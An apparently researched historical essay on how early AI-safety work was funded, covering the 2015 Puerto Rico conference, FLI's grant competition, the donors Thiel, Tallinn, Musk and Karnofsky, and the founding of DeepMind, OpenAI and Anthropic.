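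Tallinn paid for the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants and $2.9 million in spending for the year, 5% of it on conferences, mainly this one. That is about $145,000, or $1,800 per participant, roughly thirty times the Stanford Summit's cost per person. The estimate is rough because FLI rounded the percentage and may have paid some bills in 2014, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* gives a similar figure for the next conference, at least $150,000.

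The conference produced an open letter, which said that AI might help to end disease and poverty and called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction, and it was mild enough that anyone who thought AI systems should work properly could sign it. About 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year.

The attached document on research priorities was more specific. It divided the technical work into four problems:

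- **verification:** proving that a system meets its specification
- **validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted
- **security:** keeping outsiders from manipulating the system
- **control:** letting people correct the system after it has started to run

The paperclip machine is first a failure of validity, because it does exactly what its makers specified, and then a failure of control. A computer scientist could work on any of the four areas without first deciding whether an intelligence explosion was likely. The list also covered much more of ordinary computer science than MIRI's mathematical problems did.

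### The grant competition of 2015

After the conference, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. He was already willing to donate, and the letter gave him a respectable reason to do so. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and reports that he agreed with them.

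FLI offered about $6 million of the money in an open competition. Applicants had until 1 March to send a proposal of up to 1,000 words. At the end of that month, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applications had asked for a total of about $100 million, which FLI later put at $105 million in its annual report. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners.

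About 12% of all applicants therefore won a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second round. The winners received between 6% and 7% of the money that all applicants had requested. FLI's annual report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million.

The largest grant was $1.5 million for a policy research centre under Bostrom. Russell's $342,727, for work on aligning AI with human values, was the largest for a research project, and the smallest grant was $20,000. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the projects. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, planned to build systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted machines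 to work out what people value by watching what they do. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want, so a machine using them might conclude that a procrastinator enjoys missing deadlines. Other winners studied autonomous weapons, liability and the economy.

The competition's 37 grants reached beyond people who already worked on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism, plus one to the Center for Applied Rationality and one to its summer programme. Going by the names on the list, these ten received about $2.5 million, over a third of the money. Another eight went to researchers who had been in Puerto Rico, including Russell and Selman. The other 19, worth about $2.8 million, went to people with no obvious connection to the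 conference or the existing community. The Summits had produced no comparable list of newcomers doing paid work.

Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. It was pleased with the winners but thought FLI could have made applying more attractive. FLI set a 15% cap on overheads, which universities charge to cover costs such as buildings and administration. It also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, possibly for this reason. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

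By April 2017 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, by FLI's count. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers relabelling their usual work as safety research. It named no examples, and safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. For example, Stefano Ermon of Stanford won $250,000 to develop methods of probabilistic reasoning that come with guarantees of accuracy. Self-driving cars need such guarantees, but so do many systems that aren't considered dangerous.

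Daniel Dewey, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Together, these 13 projects made up about a third of the grants. Dewey acknowledged that he had not studied the projects in depth, and he was not a neutral judge, because he had helped FLI run the competition.

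### Five grantees afterwards

Russell stayed, and opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. FLI's grant helped pay for his research, but he needed much more to start a centre. Open Philanthropy listed $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust among his other funding, and did not expect him to announce the centre without substantial new funding.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study machines that act as their human operator would have wanted if involved in the decision. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for the rationality summer programme and also used FLI money for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. By December 2019 he was a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research he would lead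 there, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, the project that had written up the 2006 Dartmouth poll. She expected this and a smaller grant from FHI to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The project later surveyed thousands of AI researchers.

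These four stayed in the field, but all had been interested in AI risk before the competition, so FLI helped keep them rather than recruit them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University is a better test of recruitment. She had sat on AAAI's 2009 panel, was not in Puerto Rico and won $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. In 2018 she went to lead AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Explaining decisions is useful to banks as well as to AI safety, so her case can count as a success or a loss, depending on how broadly one defines the field.

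Five people out of 37 is a small sample, and famous people's careers are the easiest to follow. Nobody seems to have asked the roughly 260 losing teams whether they pursued their ideas anyway.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its second conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, with more than 100 guests. They produced principles for AI research, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of the guests supported. Most concerned research culture, ethics and values, such as privacy and sharing the benefits of AI widely. The last five were about the longer term, and one was that people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to the expected harm.

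The 2015 letter had avoided that subject, but one of the 23 principles in the 2017 document named it. Eventually 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning who do not appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. However, signing required no sacrifice, and a person could have signed because they supported the other 22 principles.

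Fewer people signed the principles than the milder letter. By the end of 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed FLI's July letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. That letter drew more researchers than the principles did, perhaps because it made a single concrete demand about machines that armies might soon buy, while the principles were a long list that included remote risks.

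### How much Puerto Rico changed

In FLI's review of its first full year, *2015*, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before Puerto Rico, but that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end. The comparison is uneven because signing the letter required only agreement with a few reasonable paragraphs, which takes less time and effort than thinking about safety.

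The guests were also unrepresentative of AI researchers. At least 20 of the 79 people named in the group photograph already held a post at or had helped to run MIRI, FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or FLI itself. Bill Hibbard, an old critic of the Singularity Institute, also attended. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of a student of Russell's who had long wanted AI to share human values and an Effective Altruism member "deeply interested" in AI. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the 2009 panel and later complained about alarming news coverage, is not in the photograph. Whether or not the organisers invited him, a meeting with few public sceptics was likely to end in agreement.

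The best evidence that opinion was already changing comes from *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman's slides for his talk at the conference. He recalled that the 2009 panel had found warnings from outside AI too alarmist and had seen no great urgency. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. His main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Older planning and reasoning methods had relied on someone to supply a description of the world, but a machine could now produce its own. He also cited the unexpected success of deep learning and the scale of commercial interest, but not Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings or any other publicity.

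Selman was describing a change that had happened before the San Juan conference. He had helped to organise the conference, so he had no obvious reason to play down the value of outreach. Like Horvitz's long-term study, his account suggests that FLI found researchers who were already willing to take the subject seriously.

But the conference could help researchers decide what to do. According to his slides, those who now thought that human-level AI was approaching had "no consensus on what should be done about this". MIRI had noticed the same gap in 2014. FLI gave researchers a list of problems and then offered funding to work on them. About 300 teams applied within two months, which is better evidence of interest than signatures because a proposal takes work, though some applicants were certainly more interested in the money than the subject.

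There is some evidence of an effect on other funders. Partly because of the open letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who persuaded the foundation to include language like FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy learned from this that academics such as Russell had more influence over government funding than it had thought. A newspaper story or a Summit talk could hardly have had the same result, since the official was looking for an expert to consult.

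The first half of FLI's claim is roughly right, but the second half credits the conference with a change that was already partly under way. The Puerto Rico conference probably did more to help people get paid to work on AI safety than to persuade them to take it seriously. Papers on AI safety became more common after 2015, but deep learning was advancing at the same time, so counting papers can't show how much of the increase was due to the conference.

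*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a "landmark event" in a wider history of AI researchers trying to influence how companies and governments use their work. Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre that had helped support the conference, so the praise is not independent. The paper lists groups that researchers went on to found, but the list doesn't show that the conference started this movement. One of the groups, on fairness in machine learning, dates from December 2014, the month before the conference, and the campaign against autonomous weapons had begun in 2013.

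Belfield argues that the movement succeeded because AI researchers went to the same conferences, shared a strong sense of responsibility and were hard for their employers to replace. In 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military project called Maven, and within months Google said it would not renew the contract. If a few people who are hard to replace have that much influence, spending $1,800 a head to bring 79 guests together was a sensible way to reach the rest. Such influence also helps explain why a closed meeting could matter more than a Summit with over twenty times the audience.

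Even so, the signatures came from a small part of the profession. Belfield cites estimates of about 22,000 to 300,000 skilled AI workers. The researchers who signed the Asilomar principles made up about 8% of the lowest estimate and well under 1% of the highest. Belfield expected the number of workers to grow, and doubted that a larger community that had not spent years at the same small conferences would be as cohesive.

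## How the first large donors were found

Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and Elon Musk paid for most of the grants that followed it. The field had depended on a few rich people since December 2005, when Peter Thiel first offered the Singularity Institute large-scale funding. These three gave their own money, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, mostly directed other people's. Karnofsky took the longest of the four to be persuaded.

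### Peter Thiel

It is unclear how Thiel first met the Institute. Timelines credits the leadership of Tyler Emerson, who was in charge when the Institute moved to Silicon Valley. Ten months after the move, on 20 December 2005, Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. Other supporters gave the full amount by 19 February 2006, so with Thiel's match the Institute raised $200,000 in two months. Thiel joined its advisory board six days before the fundraiser closed.

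All this happened before the first Summit, which Thiel helped lead that May, so the Summit cannot have recruited him. It did give him another way to donate. For example, he helped match the 2008 ticket payments.

Thiel was sometimes credited with money that came from several donors. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* described a $400,000 matching challenge in 2007 as Thiel's, but the Institute's announcement thanked several matching donors. The tax filings that Brandon Reinhart read for *SIAI* fit the announcement better, since they show $125,000 from Thiel that year, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's giving then grew. In February 2011, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year.

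Thiel seems to have regarded the Institute as one of several long bets on technology. Cato Unbound's short biography *Peter Thiel* lists it between a prize for reversing ageing in mice and a project to build communities at sea. The biography describes the Institute as one that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", without mentioning any danger. This description was more accurate than it sounds, since the Institute's tax returns until 2009 gave building a safe AI as part of its purpose.

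He also tried to persuade other rich people to give. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports an event at which he promised to match each guest's gifts to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that 200 people were there, so the Institute could have received at most $200,000 from the guests and the same from Thiel. The other seven organisations included the Foresight Institute, Singularity University and a foundation for research on ageing. Alongside them, AI safety looked like one more hopeful project about the future, which may have helped to attract Thiel.

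Thiel appears to have stopped giving to MIRI after 2015. By then the Thiel Foundation had given $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists everyone who has given $5,000 or more and agreed to be named. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* reports that the foundation gave $3.5 million to anti-ageing research and that Thiel gave over $1 million to the sea communities. It is not clear why he stopped funding MIRI, but he later became a critic of its cause. About twenty years after his first gift, he gave a closed-door lecture on the Antichrist, whom he pictured as a Luddite who wants to stop science. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings in which he suggests "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. MIRI had probably changed more than Thiel had, since it started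 out hoping to build AI and was by then campaigning to halt it.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, a programmer, was reading Yudkowsky in 2009. By his own account, he learned of I. J. Good's idea of a self-improving machine from Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. The two men then met. Tallinn has said that he treats an argument like a program and looks for bugs, and that if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

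The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. That is more checking than most donors do, although the staff had a strong incentive to tell this story, and a few days of conversations in the Institute's home region are not a survey of expert opinion.

Tallinn's earliest dated gift in Timelines is a matching offer that ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. He and Edwin Evans, the donor who had given $7,000 in the spring of 2004, together promised to match up to $125,000. Tallinn first spoke at a Summit in October 2011. He may have been in the audience in August 2010, but by then he had known the argument for at least a year. He used the Summit mainly to persuade other people, as he was doing in the lobby in 2012.

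Tallinn's total on MIRI's list is $1,631,447, within $5,000 of the Thiel Foundation's. That figure understates his support, because since 2017 he has given much of his money through other organizations, first the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and then the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timelines puts his grants in 2021 at $15–20 million, much of it for AI safety, after the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rose. He has described giving seed money to people who seem capable, then more if they stay and produce something. He also thinks money may mean little once human-level AI exists, which gives him a reason to spend it sooner.

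He put some of his money into companies building AI. Hsu introduces him in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Elon Musk

Musk had probably read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by August 2014, when he recommended it on Twitter. Timelines says the Institute contributed substantially to the book's publication, although Bostrom never worked there. The Puerto Rico conference then gave Musk an occasion to donate and an organisation to donate to, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It is less clear what had prepared him to take the book seriously. Newspapers printed his warnings, but there is no sign that a newspaper had alerted him to the risk.

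The Summit may deserve some of the credit. Timelines quotes a claim that it played "a key causal role in getting Max Tegmark interested and the FLI created". Tegmark had spoken at the 2011 Summit, three years before he helped found FLI. If the claim is right, the Summit brought in the most money through Tegmark, who was not a large donor himself.

This is the most direct link between a Summit and a large gift, but there are reasons for caution. The organisers must have had some reason to invite Tegmark, and the same passage praises MIRI's help with Bostrom's book, so whoever wrote it was probably friendly to MIRI. Tallinn was also already committed to the cause and might have backed something similar without Tegmark.

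### Holden Karnofsky

Several of GiveWell's followers helped draw Karnofsky into the subject by asking him whether they should donate to the Institute. He answered on GiveWell's blog on 29 June 2010, taking the risks seriously but not the Institute's case for donations. His knowledge of the subject by then came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and Michael Vassar.

Supporters tended to argue that human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of preventing it must be worth more than ordinary charity. In the comments that August, Karnofsky objected that this argument would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. He also compared it to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying for.

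A reader named Nick Beckstead objected that small chances are often worth taking. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a mugging. Suppose a donor has the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is one in a billion, or an average of about seven lives saved in a world of 7 billion people. Beckstead thought a lifetime of good donations could plausibly achieve that.

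Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. Beckstead thought people could set a lower bound on a probability even when they couldn't estimate it, but Karnofsky was not comfortable setting any lower bound, however low, on the Institute's chance of success.

Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. He agreed that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, but doubted that they were the right people to prevent one. The people he thought best placed to judge the Institute's arguments mostly ignored them, and the staff had few achievements that would impress outsiders, such as patents, products or publications in relevant fields. He said that if they had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to produce better speech recognition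 or translation software along the way. The staff were wary of proving their ability this way, because knowledge that helped anyone build general AI might also bring unfriendly AI closer.

They mentioned Tallinn, and Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. The two corresponded from 10 May to 24 June 2011, starting with a phone call that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, also joined. Tallinn did not persuade Karnofsky, who told a reader of GiveWell's blog in January 2012 that his position had not changed. In the summer of 2011, Tallinn did persuade the philosopher Huw Price, during a taxi ride in Copenhagen.

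On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published his long critique on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He challenged its ideas as well as its record. He objected, among other things, that it neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which would work out an answer, as a mapping program works out a route, and leave people to decide what to do. That he went to such trouble, and argued his case on the website of the Institute's own community, suggests he took the Institute seriously.

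Karnofsky met MIRI's staff again in October 2013 and January 2014. Open Philanthropy, which he came to run, added $1,186,000 to FLI's 2015 grant competition and had made AI risk a focus area by 2016. In August 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. Open Philanthropy says its account of the grant mainly reflects the opinions of Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey and Beckstead, the reader who had argued with Karnofsky in 2010.

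Beckstead also investigated the next grant, $3.75 million over three years from October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Timelines gives two reasons for the grant. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had written a very positive review of a MIRI paper on logic and probability. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

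In 2011 Karnofsky had asked for impressive work and some notice from qualified people, and the review provided a little of both. By 2017 there were also more organisations to fund, including university centres and company laboratories. In 2010, a donor who accepted that the risk was real but doubted the Institute had few other places to send money. The growth in options probably mattered more than any pitch, since Karnofsky had already accepted the danger by 2010.

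Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation did, and it made an even larger grant to OpenAI in 2017. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from a foundation called Good Ventures, so persuading Karnofsky gave the field access to a fortune that wasn't his. In 2012, the Summit would have looked like a failure if judged by its effect on him. It may have been one, because nothing he wrote afterwards suggests that it influenced him. But the blogs had interested him by 2010, and that interest took five years to lead to a grant.

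### What brought each of them in

The table shows what each kind of contact seems to have contributed. "None known" means only that there is no evidence of an effect.

| Funder | Early gift | Event | Text | Personal contact | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Match of $100,000, from December 2005 | None; he gave before the first Summit | None known | Probably the main route, under Emerson | None known |
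| Tallinn | Match of up to $125,000 with Evans, from December 2010 | Spoke at the Summit after he had become a donor | Yudkowsky's posts, the main route | Met Yudkowsky; asked others for rebuttals | None known |
| Musk | $10 million, January 2015 | Puerto Rico, a closed meeting, gave him an occasion | *Superintelligence* | FLI's founders | Spread his warnings; not known to have influenced him |
| Karnofsky | $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, 2015 | Planned to attend the 2010 Summit; no visible effect | LessWrong and Overcoming Bias | Vassar, Tallinn, Beckstead and GiveWell's followers | None known |

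No public event clearly brought in any of the four donors. Texts influenced at least two of them and probably Musk as well, and all four had personal contact with someone already in the field. But this is a small group, chosen because they ended up providing money. The table leaves out any other rich people who read the same posts or met the same enthusiasts and decided not to give.

### How concentrated the money was

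Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell together gave $323,000 in 2007, most of the Institute's donations that year. For 2010, the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show donations of $756,002, so Thiel's $250,000 would be about a third. The staff roughly estimated the year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, which would make his share 36% to 50%. These figures do not cover exactly the same periods.

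This dependence then eased. MIRI received about $6.6 million in donations from 2010 to 2015. The Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000 would be a quarter of that even if it had all been given in those six years, though the figure may leave out gifts Thiel made in his own name. In the summer of 2015, Soares (2015) announced that 263 donors had given $631,957, an average of about $2,400 each and 40% of the year's donations. When Thiel stopped giving, donations rose to $2.3 million in 2016 and $5.8 million in 2017.

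MIRI's funding later became concentrated again, among different donors. Open Philanthropy, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous cryptocurrency investor together gave about $37 million, roughly 60% of the $61.6 million in donations that MIRI reported from 2010 to 2024. MIRI says it has had 4,813 contributors in total.

One charity's accounts are too little to judge a whole field by, but the other early organisations also relied on very few people. James Martin's gift launched the Future of Humanity Institute, Tallinn helped to found the Cambridge centre, and FLI could not have run its 2015 competition on that scale without Musk's donation.

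### What one donor was worth

A weekend ticket to the 2009 Summit cost $498, so Thiel's $250,000 equalled the price of 502 tickets. The Institute kept less than the full price of each ticket, because it had to pay for a hall and speakers. In 2010 its total income from programmes was $158,891. Nearly all of this probably came from the Summit, since programme income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in the year after the Summit was sold. A single donor was therefore giving more than all the ticket buyers and sponsors combined.

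The sale may have brought in more money than a year of Summits. The Institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012, after none in the previous two years, and some or all of this probably came from selling the Summit.

When money is this concentrated, average attendance is a poor measure of an event's value to a fundraiser. Suppose, for illustration, that each Summit had a one in ten chance of finding a donor who would go on to give $1 million. That chance would be worth $100,000 in expected donations, about the recorded cost of the 2007 Summit, before counting any other benefit. Doubling the audience would add little unless the extra people included more potential large donors, and a dinner for twenty well-chosen guests could easily be worth more.

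The same arithmetic makes success hard to judge. If the chance of finding such a donor was one in ten at each Summit, there was a 48% chance of finding none at seven in a row. The absence of a known recruit is therefore weak evidence that the Summit was a bad bet, and one lucky meeting would be weak evidence that it was a good one. Organisers can misuse this argument to excuse almost any event, however poor the results. The paths of these four funders suggest that the chance was low for public conferences, though Tegmark is the main reason not to set it at zero.

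Small donors also mattered for reasons beyond the amount they gave. American charities generally have to show that enough of their income comes from the public, so small gifts allowed the Institute to accept larger ones. Matching offers depended on small donors too, since Thiel would give his $100,000 only after other people had given $100,000. Reinhart, who had expected to find a broad base of small donations, urged the Institute to build one because a large donor might leave.

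Reinhart pledged enough money to send one person to a short rationality camp, and then began reading the tax returns. MIRI now lists $50,050 in contributions from him.

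## AI companies that drew on the same events and donors

The Singularity Institute also helped to finance DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. This was the kind of machine the Institute was warning about. In 2010 Peter Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, more than the Thiel Foundation ever gave the Institute. By 2021 people with ties to the same circle had started two more companies with similar ambitions, OpenAI and Anthropic.

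### Hassabis and Legg

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wanted to build powerful AI before the Summit began. In Ferriss's interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby says that Hassabis had wanted to do this since he was about 17. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography written with unusual access to Hassabis. Hassabis had been the second-best chess player of his age in the world, and he ran a video game company until 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London to learn how the brain does what he wanted a computer to do.

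There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence". Legg shared the ambition but openly feared the result. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a free two-hour lecture at Birkbeck College in London, which The Lecture List advertised as an event of the UK Transhumanist Association. About 50 people came (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). Legg ended with a scenario for the early 2020s, in which he assumed that powerful desktop computers would be common and that researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, and some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers. He expected that nobody would have a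 practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

After the 2008 Summit, Wood was thinking about business plans. A year later, an AI researcher's lecture prompted him to write about the danger of AI. He considered two responses. One was to move effort from general AI to friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because so many groups worked independently. The other was to trust that AGI would take longer, which he thought was reckless. Legg and Hassabis instead chose to build AGI themselves.

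Mallaby told Ferriss that a 2009 lecture by Legg "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He almost certainly meant this one, although he recalls a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. When a listener asked how to stop superintelligence, Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is absurd. "Caused" is probably too strong, since Legg and Hassabis both already wanted to build AGI, but the lecture may have helped them decide to work together.

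### The 2010 Summit and the chessboard

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the fullest account of what Hassabis wanted from the Summit. Hodson writes that Hassabis needed one minute with Thiel and spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the talk he gave in San Francisco in August 2010 was "an alibi". In the talk, Hassabis proposed copying the brain's general methods instead of its wiring. His opening slide carried DeepMind's logo, which was the company's first public appearance.

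Thiel was a promising target because he hoped that AI would come soon, even though he was giving money to an organisation that feared it. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) leave the Summit out of their account in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation. In their version, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and the important conversation took place at a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, which had a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and told the reporters, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year." According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value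 but different strengths, and Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day.

The two accounts mostly fit together. Someone who had come to California for the Summit could easily also go to a party at the home of its best-known backer, and DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) lists the Summit talk and says that chess helped Hassabis get funding. The accounts differ on whether Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting, as the Times reports, or winning the invitation, as Hodson does. The Times quotes Hassabis himself, whereas he refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Mallaby's version, as retold in the blog Millicosm's *Book Review*, gives Legg a larger part. In it, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. If Legg could get them in, the invitation may not have taken a year to win.

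The sources also disagree about who made the decision. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel chose to invest at the first pitch. Mallaby gives more credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, who overcame his colleagues' doubts about a London company and offered to fly there for board meetings. Mallaby told Ferriss that about $2 million bought half the company. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million in all, so other investors must have supplied about £600,000.

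Jaan Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, though he often gets credit for funding the company alongside Thiel. He corrected this himself in reply to an online comment. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the $650 million Google reportedly paid in 2014, a 1% stake would have been worth $6.5 million, about four times what he has given directly to MIRI.

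The Summit helped DeepMind, a company building AGI, in the way its organisers had hoped it would help AI safety. Hassabis arrived as a stranger with an unfashionable idea, met the right people and left with a funder. Yudkowsky's introduction may have mattered more than the chance to speak, but Hassabis probably owed both to the Institute. This is the clearest case of the Summit changing what someone was able to do next.

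### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Hassabis also met Elon Musk through Thiel's network, around 2012, at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. The two later had lunch at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* about two years later, and Hassabis, himself an AI developer, may well have prepared him to take the book seriously.

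Millicosm's review says that Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, unintentionally brought the company to Google's attention by bragging about it to Larry Page, who then ran Google. Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson says it had plenty of cash. Mallaby's book says Founders Fund withdrew as the lead investor in a round meant to raise $65 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. That was a lot of money for a company with no product, but Hassabis was competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

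Musk lost his influence over DeepMind when Google bought it, and he distrusted Page. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, the two argued about whether machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several AI researchers and Sam Altman, who ran a programme for start-ups. They founded OpenAI at the end of that year.

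Altman had the idea before the quarrel. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk, in an e-mail released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he suggested a large project whose technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Both men wanted a rival to Google, which by then owned DeepMind.

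The Puerto Rico conference had taken place that January. Musk spoke there, and DeepMind's founders helped to organise it. The group photograph includes Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist, but not Altman. The conference brought several of the future rivals together and was the occasion for Musk's $10 million gift to safety research. It may also have shown Musk that leading researchers would discuss AGI seriously, which would have made a new laboratory look more practical. But he had already known Hassabis for about two years and had seen Google buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues do not mention the conference in their account of OpenAI's origins, and the motive given in Altman's e-mail is sufficient without it.

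Anthropic came out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, led OpenAI's work on large language models. He thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making the laboratory too commercial. He and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 a group of about 15 started Anthropic to develop AI under much tighter controls. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic too.

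### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind to get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his severest critics, and he offered no details. But the charge is a serious one for people who spent years on outreach. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

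1. Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity also implies that people can build it and that it would be immensely powerful.
2. Some of those who heard the warnings, or met the people giving them, went on to build AI or pay for it.
3. Without the outreach they would have started later or not at all.
4. Their companies made the whole field faster, instead of doing what others would soon have done anyway.
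5. The time lost was worth more than the safety research that these companies made possible.

Musk is the best evidence that a warning about AI can attract investment. He heard about the danger from Hassabis and responded by buying shares. Thiel heard many warnings at the Institute's events, and none of them deterred him from investing.

Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI, so warnings about AI did not inspire DeepMind, but outreach did help to launch it. The founders needed money to pay researchers, and in 2010 it came through the Institute's contacts. The Institute's staff understood the risk of encouraging AGI development, which was why they told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they were wary of producing impressive software. Yet half a year earlier, Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis and Legg to the Institute's main donor.

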